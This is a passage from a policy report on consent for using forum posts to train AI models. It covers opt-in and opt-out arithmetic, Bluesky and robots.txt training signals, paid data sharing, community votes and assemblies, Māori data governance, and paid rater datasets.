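People's opinions are the same in every row. When the request reaches everyone, opt-out keeps a little over twice as many pairs as opt-in. When it reaches a tenth of people, opt-in keeps about 15 pairs in 100,000, and opt-out keeps roughly 6,000 times as many. Of the 1.37 million training pairs that Kumar and colleagues took from Reddit, opt-in would keep about 209 and opt-out about 1.25 million.

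Opt-in also gives a developer who wants more data a reason to write a notice that people will read and answer, whereas under opt-out the developer gets more data if people don't read the notice. A company's report that "only 2% of users objected" therefore means little unless it also says how many users saw the notice. A reviewer should ask how many people the developer tried to contact, how many messages arrived, and how many people agreed, refused or didn't answer.

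These figures only illustrate how the rules work. The rates come from a 2016 survey about academic research on tweets, and the two percentages answer different questions. People may be much less willing to help a company train a chatbot. In noyb's poll, 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. If only that share opted in, about 34 pairs in 100,000 would remain, even if everyone answered.

The calculation also assumes that the three authors decide independently. Members of the same forum probably think alike, so more pairs would remain. Suppose 80% of people consent in half of a developer's forums and 26.8% in the other half. The average is still 53.4%, but 27% of pairs would remain instead of 15%, most of them from the forums with higher consent. The calculation also leaves out the anonymous voters.

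Other kinds of training need fewer people to agree. A persona built only from the regular's own words needs only their permission. If it also uses the questions they answered, the person who asked each question must agree too. A safety example may need permission only from the post's author, though the post may describe someone else. Opt-in is therefore most workable for personas, where one person has the most at stake, and least workable for preference pairs, where each person contributes very little.

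### Who is missing from the remaining data

People who opt in still read messages from the forum, trust the developer enough to answer, and like the idea or at least don't mind it. Their judgement may differ from the whole forum's, and the need for three authors makes any difference larger.

Suppose men and women write equally often on a forum, and 10% of the men and 4% of the women opt in, the same shares that welcomed Meta's plan in noyb's poll. Men would then have written 71% of the remaining posts. Pairs with three male authors would rise from 12.5% of the data to 36%, while pairs with three female authors would fall from 12.5% to 2.3%. The poll measured what people wanted rather than what they would agree to, so the real imbalance could be smaller. A developer that intends to teach a model how to advise families should still check for it.

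An opt-out dataset resembles the forum more closely than an opt-in one, largely because it includes people who never learned they had a choice. If notices reach 10% of authors, the other 90% are in that position, including people who have died or lost access to their accounts. Objections may also skew the dataset. If the people who worry most about privacy also tend to advise discretion, removing their replies would make a model slightly more likely to recommend telling everyone about the brother's loan.

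A developer could try to correct the imbalance by giving more weight to pairs from groups that seldom consented. It would need to know members' age, sex or background, which a pseudonymous forum doesn't record and many members would rather not reveal. Guessing those details from people's posts, as the Zurich researchers did, would create a new privacy problem.

### A million Bluesky posts

In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts. According to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, the project page suggested using it to train and test language models and to study how people post and reply, but ruled out impersonating users or extracting their personal information. Nobody had asked the users for permission, which caused an outcry. Many of them had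 left X because it trained AI on their posts. Van Strien removed the dataset and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

The removal did little to keep the posts out of AI datasets. 404 Media reported that other people soon published larger collections, including one of almost 300 million posts. The protest could only influence people who cared what users thought.

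Bluesky's network is designed to let any developer read public posts, so the company couldn't simply close off the data. It said it wanted a way for users to tell outsiders whether they consented. mackuba.eu's *ATProto blog posts collection* (2025) dates its proposal, "User Intents for Data Reuse", to March 2025. The proposal describes a machine-readable preference signal attached to a user's account. According to Fediverse Report, users could state separate preferences about generative AI, bulk datasets, public archives and "bridging", which copies posts to other networks. Their choices would apply in every app built on the AT Protocol, the system underlying Bluesky.

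The default would be "undefined", and each project would decide whether it could use the posts of people who had expressed no preference. That leaves open the question that matters most in the arithmetic above, because if few people find the setting, nearly every account will stay undefined.

Some users reacted angrily, as if Bluesky were inviting AI companies to scrape their posts. The technology writer Molly White found this odd, since the signal was meant to address scraping that was already happening. She thought it was a good proposal, but one that depended on scrapers choosing to respect it, though legal enforcement could build on it later. Her defence is persuasive because a collector that ignores a clear refusal can't plausibly claim that it didn't know, which is useful even before any law requires compliance.

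The proposal has since made little visible progress at Bluesky. The protocol team's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (Bluesky, 2026) doesn't mention it, and in April 2026 a developer commenting on a related project said it had "stalled". In September 2026 Bluesky released another account-wide signal, described in *Using the Content Visibility Declaration* (Ray, 2026). People can use it to ask apps not to promote their posts through recommendation algorithms, and apps treat those who haven't set it as having no objection. Bluesky therefore has a working way to publish users' wishes across many apps, but its *Visibility preferences* lists no setting for AI training.

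Outside developers have continued the work. One of them, ngerakines, designed a more detailed record, which a community project adopted on 25 April 2026. It lets people allow or refuse four uses separately:

- training, which includes fine-tuning and learning from human feedback
- looking up posts while answering a question
- generating content from a person's data, including imitations of their style and synthetic personas
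- converting posts into embeddings.

People can also make exceptions, such as refusing training in general but allowing it for one named organisation. The regular on the family forum could use a record like this to permit training but refuse to be turned into a character. The woman could not use it to let a model learn English from her thread but not a verdict on her family, because both count as training.

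Commenters raised two further problems in *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026). One thought ordinary users would understand purposes, such as scientific use, better than stages of development. Another, whose company attaches preferences to individual files, pointed out that people often repost work they have no right to license. An account-wide "yes" from someone who reposts a work could then appear to cover its author.

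### What robots.txt can express

Most forums give individual users no way to signal a preference and rely on the site's robots.txt file, which has no standard rule for what crawlers may do with the pages they fetch. Site owners work around this by writing rules for particular crawlers. *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site owners by AI観測ラボ, explains that a site can block the crawler OpenAI uses for training and allow the one it uses for search. The owner has to know the name of every company's crawler, and a new company's crawler isn't blocked until the owner adds a rule for it.

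The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a common method since early 2025. Its draft distinguishes between training AI on a page, using the page in an AI answer, and listing it in search results. The draft was still unfinished in October 2026.

At the end of that month, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal for refusing AI training, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but addresses it to a special name that stands for AI training instead of to a crawler. The site can refuse training on everything except, say, its press releases. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, cautions that much of the coverage left out how the announcements relate to the IETF's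 continuing work. Kelley's draft is an individual proposal, not an agreed standard.

The signal is an opt-out. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, no rule already in a site's file counts as a refusal under the new scheme, not even one that blocks all crawlers. An abandoned forum whose owner no longer edits the file will therefore never send the signal.

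Companies also plan to apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google the signal will also stop Gemini from using a site's pages to support its answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that relied on them will lose protection unless they switch. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour the signal for "foundational generative AI training" and expects to implement it in the coming months.

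"Foundational" could refer only to a model's general language training, which usually comes before preference training. A developer who read the promise that way could still use a forum's votes to decide which answers the model prefers. OpenAI may intend the promise to cover preference training too, but it had not yet published details of its implementation. A reviewer should ask whether a developer applies such a refusal to every stage of training, including when it uses ready-made datasets.

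| Signal | Who sets it | What it can separate | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared robots.txt signal | The site's operator | Pages, but not kinds of training | Announced by four companies |
| Bluesky's 2025 proposal | The account holder | Generative AI, bridging, bulk datasets and archives | Not offered as a setting |
| Community record for the AT Protocol | The account holder | Training, personas, use in answers and embeddings | Published, but collectors need not read it |

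None of these signals separates training a model's values from other training. Robots.txt has another drawback for forums. It applies to web addresses, and a thread has one address but many authors. The woman might refuse while the author of the lawyer reply agrees, but the file could record only one answer for the page, chosen by the platform's operator. An operator can also refuse crawlers and license the same posts to a developer, who then doesn't need to crawl the site.

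Obeying any of these signals remains voluntary in most places, although European regulators consider a site's robots.txt file when they assess scraping. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that the four companies have also given different timelines. Advertisers never widely adopted an earlier voluntary signal, Do Not Track, a 2009 setting that let people ask websites not to track them, because they had no incentive to. However, the developers of several models have respected Do Not Train, a registry of works whose owners refuse AI training. Both examples suggest that a signal works when collectors have a reason to obey it.

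### Selling an archive for a dollar

Payment might persuade people who would ignore a polite request. For *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) ran two survey experiments, each with 1,250 American X users. They asked whether participants would share a download of their X data and, if so, for how much. Some participants could only donate the data to researchers. Others considered an offer from a single researcher, or a marketplace where many buyers could each pay for a copy.

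The researchers suggested prices of either 25 cents to $1 or $1 to $1.75. Participants then named the lowest price they would accept, knowing the sale would go ahead only if that price was no higher than a hidden amount. This procedure is meant to encourage honest answers, because asking for too much could lose the sale.

In the first experiment, 67% of participants were willing to share their data. Offering money raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with donation, and the marketplace raised it by 6.8 points compared with a single offer. Suggesting a higher price in the marketplace made no further difference. Nearly 64% of participants in the marketplace groups named a price within the range they had seen. They may have taken that range as a guide to a fair price, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would ask for if nobody suggested a figure.

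A low price per copy can still add up. A marketplace sale required at least 25 willing buyers, so someone who asked for 50 cents could receive $12.50. A single buyer would pay $100,000 for 100,000 archives at a dollar each, less than 0.2% of the $60 million that Google reportedly pays Reddit each year. Finding and persuading the sellers would cost extra, but a large developer could still afford to pay people directly.

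Participants in the second experiment were 5.5 points less willing to sell to small and medium-sized companies than to university researchers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about six points, so the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 12 points. Participants were also told that the buyers were not big technology firms, so the result is weak evidence of how willing people would be to sell to Google or OpenAI. A tool that removed sensitive data before sharing made no significant difference either.

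Participants didn't hand over any archives, and learned at the end that nobody would ask them to. Real sales would probably attract fewer people. Alizadeh and Gilardi note that data donation projects suffer from low response rates and many dropouts, and selling an archive involves much of the same work.

Payment can make consent more voluntary, because people who decline it give up only the money, whereas people who reject a forum's terms can't use the forum. It also gives contributors a share of the benefit. But paying people doesn't inform them about what they are agreeing to. Among people unwilling to sell their data to researchers in the first experiment, 60% were concerned about who would use it and 58% about the study's purpose, and paying more would not address either concern.

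Payment also does little for the other people in a conversation. An X archive includes private messages that others sent to its owner, and the owner can't consent for them. For preference pairs, raising each author's rate of agreement from 53.4% to 67% would double the share of pairs that remains, from 15% to 30%, but only if every author received the offer.

If a developer buys judgements from whoever accepts the lowest price, people who need the money or care least about the use will have more influence on the model. A dollar may also matter a great deal to one person and nothing to another. A developer should set a flat rate, recruit sellers with a range of views, and tell them what the model will learn. People may be owed compensation after training has finished, but paying them then can't create consent to something that has already happened.

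### Whether anyone can consent to AI training

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent to generative AI has three limits that would remain even if a developer reached every author.

The "scope problem" is that nobody can foresee what a model will produce from their data. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could generate the actor's voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. They argue that consent to the original use can't meaningfully extend to countless later outputs.

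The "temporality problem" is that people consent at one moment, but the effects continue. A model keeps what it has learned, developers adapt it, and its outputs can become training data for other models. Someone who changes her mind can't remove her data's influence as easily as she gave permission, and a later developer may not know whose data the model was trained on.

The "autonomy trap" is that people may freely consent to things that reduce their freedom later. By agreeing to share data, they can help build systems that predict their behaviour, affect whether they get a loan or a job, or speak in their style. Pistilli and Trevelin mention that chatbots trained on Reddit conversations may reproduce the style and views of active members without those members knowing.

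These objections are serious when applied to a checkbox that permits "AI training" without limit, but less convincing when applied to consent in general, because people validly agree to many things whose results they can't predict. An author who publishes a novel doesn't know how readers will use it, and a patient can agree to an operation without imagining every complication. Both need to know what kind of thing they are permitting and what the main risks are. The voice actor knew this when she agreed to audiobooks. If the company then sells her voice for political adverts, it has exceeded her consent, but that doesn't show she was unable to consent.

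Pistilli and Trevelin themselves cite an idea that supports this reply. Catherine Flick, following the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, treats informed consent as a waiver of "normative expectations". On this account, a person who consents sets aside one rule that others would otherwise have to follow and leaves the other rules in force. The woman expects outsiders not to copy her thread for their own purposes. She could waive that expectation to let a developer train a detector for financial abuse, without also letting a chatbot retell her story. She doesn't need to foresee every output of the detector, but the developer needs to state what it will and won't do.

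A similar reply applies to time. People can knowingly make decisions they can't fully reverse, such as giving an interview for publication. An honest request would tell the woman the deadline for withdrawing, the models her permission covers, and what the developer can't undo after the deadline. Her consent would be harder to revoke than is ideal, but she wouldn't have been misled about that.

Autonomy is a bigger concern in some uses than in others. Someone who contributes a few training pairs to a model's general tendency to recommend caution gives up hardly any control over their own life. A regular forum member has much more to lose from a persona that sounds like them and may keep giving advice they no longer believe. Such a persona calls for a time limit and a right for that person to inspect it before release.

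The reply holds only if developers can keep their promises. A company that publishes a model's weights can't stop others from retraining the model for purposes that the contributors refused. It should tell contributors this when it asks for their consent, and shouldn't promise limits that it can't enforce. A person can also waive only her own expectations. If the forum's members have agreed that nobody will copy threads elsewhere, the woman's permission doesn't release the developer from its obligations to the people who answered her.

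## Ask communities: moderators, votes and assemblies

The people who answered the woman can refuse a developer's request, but their refusal may change very little, because the developer can learn how the forum generally judges family disputes from the members who agree. Members who object therefore have to act together to protect their interest in how the forum's judgments are used.

### Why one person's refusal may have no effect

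Barocas and Nissenbaum describe this problem in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014). Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few women had told the company by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts found what was distinctive about those women's purchases and looked for the same pattern in everyone else's, so the company could make a good guess about customers who had disclosed nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority", and point out that a person's refusal matters less the more closely those who agree resemble the whole population.

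The same is true of votes. Suppose the family forum prefers caution to confrontation in 70% of comparisons. If a developer gets permission to use 1,000 comparisons chosen at random, its estimate will usually be within three percentage points of 70%. Permission for another 100,000 would hardly change the model's advice. If the people who give permission are not typical, refusals do affect the advice, but perhaps not as the refusers would like, because the model will then present a minority's view as the forum's.

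*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) explains why stronger individual rights don't solve this. Data law mostly deals with the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data. Viljoen adds a "horizontal" relation between that person and everyone who shares some feature with them. In one of her hypothetical cases, Adam, a former gang member, uploads photos of his tattoos to a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains a recognition tool on the photos, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to the use and approves of the result, so nobody has violated his rights. But nobody asked Ben, who bears the consequences. Viljoen concludes that interests like Ben's need collective, democratic institutions to represent them.

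Her argument supports asking groups, but also shows the limits of asking a forum. Ben doesn't have to belong to the tattoo site, and most people who take a chatbot's advice about their relatives will never have visited the family forum. Members can speak for their own interest in how outsiders use their judgement and their private norms, but not for the people who will receive the advice. Those people need other protection, such as independent testing of the model.

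A forum doesn't own every norm its members share. Many lawyers and other forums, for example, also recommend seeing a lawyer before a confrontation. A forum has the strongest claim to be asked for consent when a developer wants a model to represent the forum, or when its norms protect members by being unknown to outsiders.

### How many communities a developer would have to ask

Developers can often ask a community for consent even when asking each member isn't feasible. Three of the preference datasets described earlier drew on 18, 50 and 187 subreddits. If each request took ten hours, asking all 187 moderator teams would take one employee about a year. A developer that collects text from the whole web can't ask every forum, but one that chose particular communities because of their values already has a list of communities to ask.

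It could ask in three ways.

| | Moderators decide | Members vote | An assembly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few volunteers' time | Weeks of discussion, and work to check who may vote | From about 15 to 2,000 person-days, plus staff and experts |
| Whom the decision binds | The developer, if it signs an agreement | The developer and moderators, if they promised to follow the result | Nobody, unless the developer or a regulator promised to follow it |
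| What a dissenter can do | Appeal to the moderators or ask to be left out | Campaign, vote no or ask to be left out | Submit arguments if the organisers allow it, or ask to be left out |

People can opt out only if the developer offers that choice or the law requires it. These procedures do not remove anyone's rights under data protection law or replace the platform's permission.

### Permission from moderators

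To ask moderators, a developer reads the forum's rules, sends a short proposal, answers questions and waits for a written decision. One organiser of the subreddit r/AskHistorians, who often handles requests from researchers, wants a proposal to explain why the work matters to the community, what data it needs and how the researchers will get it. The proposal should also say what the moderators would have to do, so they can tell whether they have time.

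*Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine workshops with 64 people from r/AskHistorians, Wikipedia, the addiction recovery site InTheRooms and CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates. The communities relied on a few "guardians" to deal with researchers. Members trusted the guardians because they saw more of the community than anyone else and often understood the risks better. One Wikipedia organiser compared them to review boards, a role they had taken on because the official boards didn't fully capture the community's interests.

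Moderators have also approved experiments on live forums. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a trial in which every community had sought to take part and had agreed to it. The researchers named a community only with its moderators' consent. The trial tested a moderation tool that many communities presumably wanted. A developer who wants a community's archive offers less in return and should expect more refusals.

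The work falls on volunteers. Wikipedia once had a committee to screen research proposals, but it couldn't keep up with their number and variety. It left behind written guidelines and a project registry, which need less labour. Workshop participants also worried that many small demands would add up. In one case they discussed, researchers planned to survey 100,000 Wikipedians and realised only partway through that they couldn't reach that many. They had therefore taken up volunteers' time for little benefit.

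Moderators are rarely elected. On Reddit, whoever creates a community becomes its first moderator and can appoint others. The trust that Zent and colleagues found doesn't establish that moderators may give away a community's archive. The team recruited through organisers it already knew, in communities willing to collaborate. It had planned to include the Linux community but dropped it on the advice of its contact there, because the team's university had harmed that community. Members who distrust researchers or their own moderators were probably under-represented.

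A moderator's lack of a mandate from members matters more when the moderator approves than when they refuse. After a refusal, anyone who disagrees can still offer their own posts, whereas approval would let a developer use posts by people who had no part in the decision. A developer should therefore accept a moderator's refusal as final for the forum's archive, but treat approval as permission to approach the members.

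Moderators may also feel that they have no real choice. "Sabrina", one of 12 people interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, moderates a platform whose data trains language models. She felt she had to either leave a community that meant a great deal to her or let companies use her work, and said "you don't have any sort of voice". She knew about the training because she was also a researcher, and said that many of her fellow moderators weren't thinking about it. She is only one person, but her account suggests that a developer may have to explain to moderators how it will use the conversations before asking for permission.

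Moderators have sometimes had more power, as in 2023, when they made over 8,000 subreddits private to protest against Reddit's new charges for data access. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* links the protest to Reddit's dealings with AI companies, though many moderators mainly wanted to save independent apps that the charges would force to close. Reddit can now prevent such a protest, so a developer that promises to accept moderators' refusal would give them a say that Reddit doesn't.

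### A vote of members

A vote addresses the complaint that nobody elected the moderators. Before voting opens, the developer publishes its proposal, members discuss it for a few weeks, and the moderators announce who may vote and what majority is needed. Each use should have its own question on the ballot, since members of the family forum might allow a detector for financial abuse but refuse a character modelled on the regulars.

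No forum seems to have held a binding vote on whether a developer may train a model on its archive. Wikipedia comes closest by encouraging researchers to register their plans and seek consensus before they begin. Some workshop participants proposed voting on research, but they were imagining how it might work.

A proposal can win a community vote with the support of only a small share of the people whose posts would be used. Suppose 20,000 accounts have posted on the family forum over the years and 2,000 are still active. If 300 people vote and 210 say yes, the proposal wins 70% of the vote, but it has the support of only 10.5% of active members and about 1% of the people whose posts the developer wants. Those voters are probably the members most attached to the forum, and they don't include the woman who came once for help and left.

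A minimum turnout would help with inactive members, but not with people who have left. The simplest remedy is to let a vote cover only posts written after it, and to use older posts only if the people who wrote them agree individually. The developer loses most of the archive this way, but former members' silence is not counted as support.

Pseudonyms also make fraud easy. One person may hold several accounts, and outsiders with strong views about AI may join just to vote. Limiting the vote to accounts that posted before the announcement would keep out most of these outsiders, but it would exclude people who only read. The ballot should be secret, particularly on a support forum, where explaining a "no" might mean revealing a personal fear.

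### An assembly drawn by lot

An assembly gives a smaller group time to understand the question. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have advised governments on subjects such as abortion and climate change. The process has five stages:

- A company or regulator submits a written request that describes the proposed use, the reason for it and its likely effects.
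- Organisers invite a random sample of the people affected, then draw members by lot from those who accept, so that the group matches the wider population in age, gender and other respects. Kyi and colleagues suggest taking attitudes to privacy into account too.
- Members learn about the subject from the company, independent experts and campaigners, and question them.
- They deliberate in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator, and may negotiate conditions.
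- They accept, accept with conditions or reject. If the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with different members reconsiders the decision.

Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward. Kyi and colleagues also want individuals to be able to opt out of the collective decision.

They work through an example close to this report's subject. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for images that users have uploaded, to train an image generator. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before they could have foreseen such a product. The platforms face criticism and ask for an assembly, which the data protection authority runs. It includes people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in other people's photos, and a separate assembly brings together women and racialised people. The assembly refuses consent because the original agreement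 didn't cover this use. The companies may ask again about images uploaded after people knew that generative AI existed.

Kyi and colleagues imagined this assembly and its verdict, using a method called speculative design, and had an expert on citizens' assemblies check that the description was realistic. The refusal is therefore not evidence of what real people would decide. There is better evidence that randomly chosen people can handle hard questions. In a study Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of the policies that such assemblies proposed had more than 90% agreement. Assemblies organised with Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed what the public wants from AI, which is a different question from whether particular people permit the use of their posts.

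Kyi and colleagues give no budget, but assemblies can take a lot of time. A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members who meet for about 20 days, or 2,000 person-days in total. A small council of 15 might meet for one or two days. Organisers often send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to fill an assembly, far more than the family forum's 2,000 active members. A forum could manage a small council, but a full assembly makes more sense for a platform or a country deciding about a whole category of use.

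The proposal's most useful idea for forums is to include people who never posted. A panel on the family forum's archive could reserve seats for people whose relatives write about them online. The people in those seats would represent the interests of the woman's brother and mother better than any vote of forum members.

The proposal is less clear about what happens if an assembly splits. If 60% favour a use, neither acceptance nor rejection reaches 75%. The safe rule is that the developer may not use the data without a sufficient majority in favour, and the organisers should announce this rule beforehand. Otherwise a company could decide that a split vote leaves it free to proceed. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may try to influence the members and that collective decisions reduce individual choice. They also accept that European law requires more specific consent than an assembly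 can easily give, and suggest that an assembly could set defaults which individuals then accept or change.

### Members as partners in building the model

All three procedures end in a decision about a plan the developer has written. In 2026, Zent and colleagues proposed a partnership that would involve members earlier. It has three foundations.

The first is to start with a community's own documents. Rules, guides and wikis record what members have worked out, so researchers needn't ask them to explain the basics. r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView have published research guidelines that cover scraping and privacy. Zent and colleagues describe these guidelines as "effectively encoding consent", which goes too far if a few moderators wrote them or if they cover only academic research. The guidelines are good evidence of what a community forbids, but weaker evidence that each member has agreed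 to what they allow.

The second foundation is discussion in the places where a community already debates its rules. In one invented example, a mental health forum has to choose between removing harmful posts and letting people speak honestly. Members decide to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harm now. A dataset of votes would show which posts were popular, but probably not that distinction or the reasons for it.

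The third, which they call "collective meaning cascades", deals with how people revise their idea of a good answer as they see what a model produces. Suppose the judgments of a model trained on r/ChangeMyView's old arguments don't match the awards members gave. The forum's guide may have left out a tactic that works, the preferences may be out of date, or the awards may reflect a bias. Members look at examples and decide which explanation is right, then the community updates its guide and the researchers update the model. For a family forum, this would stop a model from repeating advice from 2012 indefinitely.

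The examples are hypothetical, and Zent and colleagues admit serious barriers. Some communities have no shared goals or no habit of discussing them. Organisers and frequent posters may dominate, while people who mostly read stay silent. A disputed decision can split a community, and an open process lets hostile participants feed the model bad data. Some forums are so tired of researchers that they have banned surveys. Zent and colleagues also accept that taking part is work and that researchers should pay people where appropriate, even if the community benefits. They insist that communities must be able to decline.

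They followed r/ChangeMyView's guidelines themselves by describing the paper to the subreddit's moderators beforehand, showing them the invented examples and quoting no members. This was easier than asking for an archive, but it respected the moderators' authority by informing them while they could still object.

### What Māori data governance can and can't offer

Indigenous peoples have the most developed practice of treating data as a collective concern. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They require that a people benefit from data about them and have authority over its use, in addition to any protection for individuals.

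Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. It has built speech recognition and a pronunciation app for te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku's models use only material that people contributed with full consent, including about 1,000 hours of speech from three decades of recordings, and contributors keep ownership. An interviewee in the article calls information about a family or tribe "inherently collective", because many people hold it at once.

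Te Hiku's *kaitiakitanga* licence is named after a Māori concept of guardianship. Outsiders who want to use its language tools must sign a binding agreement that prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and anything else inconsistent with Māori control of that data. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* (2022) describes the organisation's broader approach, which treats Māori self-determination over data as a way of life based on custom rather than a set of legal clauses. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that they aren't lost.

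Forums could copy several of these practices. Te Hiku obtains contributors' consent and also keeps collective control of the data. It lists purposes the data may not be used for, and someone remains responsible for the data after the speakers have gone.

The authority behind the licence is much harder to copy. Te Hiku belongs collectively to five named *iwi*, or tribes, according to RNZ's *Media Releases*. Te Whata's *Terms of use* require people who manage an iwi's information on the data platform to guarantee that the iwi has authorised them. A pseudonymous forum moderator can't give such a guarantee, because a forum usually has no legal existence or agreed list of members. Māori claims also rest on ancestry, a treaty and a history of colonisation, and a shared interest in family advice doesn't give people the same standing.

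Control of the material differs too. Te Hiku holds its own archive, while the family forum's posts sit on a company's servers and each author owns their own words. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes a similar problem among Indigenous communities. During a project to write licences for traditional knowledge, their most urgent concern was material whose copyright they didn't hold. The organisation turned to labels stating what a community expects of users. A forum could likewise publish its conditions, but it would often depend on the developer or the platform to honour them.

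### When the majority is safe and a minority isn't

A group's permission is most dangerous when the risks fall on a few members. Suppose an assembly for the family forum has 40 members, four of whom are hiding from violent relatives. All four oppose the use because a detail in an old thread could reveal where they live. If everyone else agrees, the proposal passes with 90%, above the 75% that Kyi and colleagues suggest. Good sampling can therefore include at-risk members in an assembly without protecting them.

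An assembly may include no one from a smaller group. If 3% of community members belong to the group, an assembly of 30 drawn at random has a 40% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for people willing to identify themselves. A separate meeting for those at most risk, as in the imagined assembly on images, would help only if its refusal could affect the decision.

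The better protection is to limit what a majority can decide. A majority can set conditions for using the forum's general judgement, but it shouldn't be able to approve the release of a thread that could lead someone's former husband to her. The developer should include such a thread only if its author agrees. Any member should also be able to keep their posts out without giving a reason. Because refusing can draw attention to a member, refusals should go privately to someone who won't pass on names.

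Opting out doesn't remove the harm that Barocas and Nissenbaum identified, since a model can still learn about the minority from everyone else. They suggest following medicine, where reviewers must judge a treatment or study acceptable before a patient signs a consent form. Similarly, someone outside both the forum and the developer should check whether the use could harm a minority before any vote. A large majority in favour doesn't make the use safe if the finished model could expose the forum's coded warnings about abusive relatives.

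A majority vote can also be too restrictive. If the forum refuses but the person who wrote the lawyer reply wants to contribute, the developer can accept that person's own words. The developer shouldn't reconstruct the thread around them or advertise the model as representing the forum.

### What a community agreement should contain

For the family forum, a written agreement would need to cover at least the following:

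- **Authority.** It names who agreed and by what procedure, with the turnout and result of any vote. It also discloses any payment to moderators, who shouldn't profit personally from saying yes.
- **Posts.** It lists the dates and sections covered, excludes threads about violence and other serious risks, and explains how the developer will treat posts by people who have left.
- **Purposes.** The developer may use votes to teach a general preference for cautious advice, for example, but may not imitate a member, name the forum in its marketing or sell the data. Anything unlisted needs a new request.
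- **Individual refusal.** Members have at least several weeks to opt out privately before training starts, and the developer tells former members through every channel it has.
- **Benefits.** The forum receives something its members chose and a plain account of what the developer learned.
- **Testing.** Members can try the model before release, and the developer pays them for the work. They can stop it from being presented as the forum's view.
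- **Duration and breach.** Permission expires after a fixed period, and the agreement sets out what the developer must do if it breaks a term. Since a forum may be unable to sue, the platform or an independent charity should sign too and have the power to enforce it.

For a Reddit community, the developer should get Reddit's approval for the agreement first. An abandoned forum may have nobody left who can sign. The platform can't declare itself the community's representative, so the developer would have to rely on whichever former members it can find and persuade.

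## Recruit people who agree to take part instead

When a forum refuses a developer's request, or nobody is left to answer it, the developer can ask other people how a model should respond. Researchers have recruited people in four main ways: paying them to rate a model's answers, inviting the public to propose principles, asking volunteers to write conversations, and offering free use of a chatbot in return for the chat logs. A developer who harvests posts instead should have to explain why none of these would have worked.

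The usual explanation for not recruiting participants is cost. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note that collecting people's judgements is expensive and complex, which encourages researchers to scrape them from sites such as Reddit. Their own project makes it possible to estimate the expense.

### Paying people to rate answers

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The participants were born in 75 countries, though 42% came from the UK or the US. After each participant completed a survey about their background and values, the researchers asked them to hold six short conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message,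 and the participant scored every reply on a slider. The dataset has 8,011 conversations. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

In the consent form, the researchers explained the task, warned that the models might produce harmful text, and said they would publish the data without names for future research. Participants could stop at any time, though they lost the pay for an unfinished stage, and they had 14 days to withdraw their data. The researchers also promise to remove the data of anyone who asks later and can prove who they are. But the dataset's licence allows more than the research described in the form. It lets anyone use the data to develop AI and lets companies use the participants' own words commercially. Someone who discussed abortion for a university study may not have expected a company to train a product on the conversation.

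The researchers knew who had given each rating, which a forum's vote totals don't show, so they could test whose tastes a model would serve. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's top choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others. When the researchers let 100 white participants pick the model, the choice suited the whole population well on average but left non-white people worse off.

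*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger project called Community Alignment. This public dataset from Meta has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the person's country and education. Good pay doesn't show what people agreed to, so a developer who wants to reuse the dataset should ask Meta for the terms the raters accepted.

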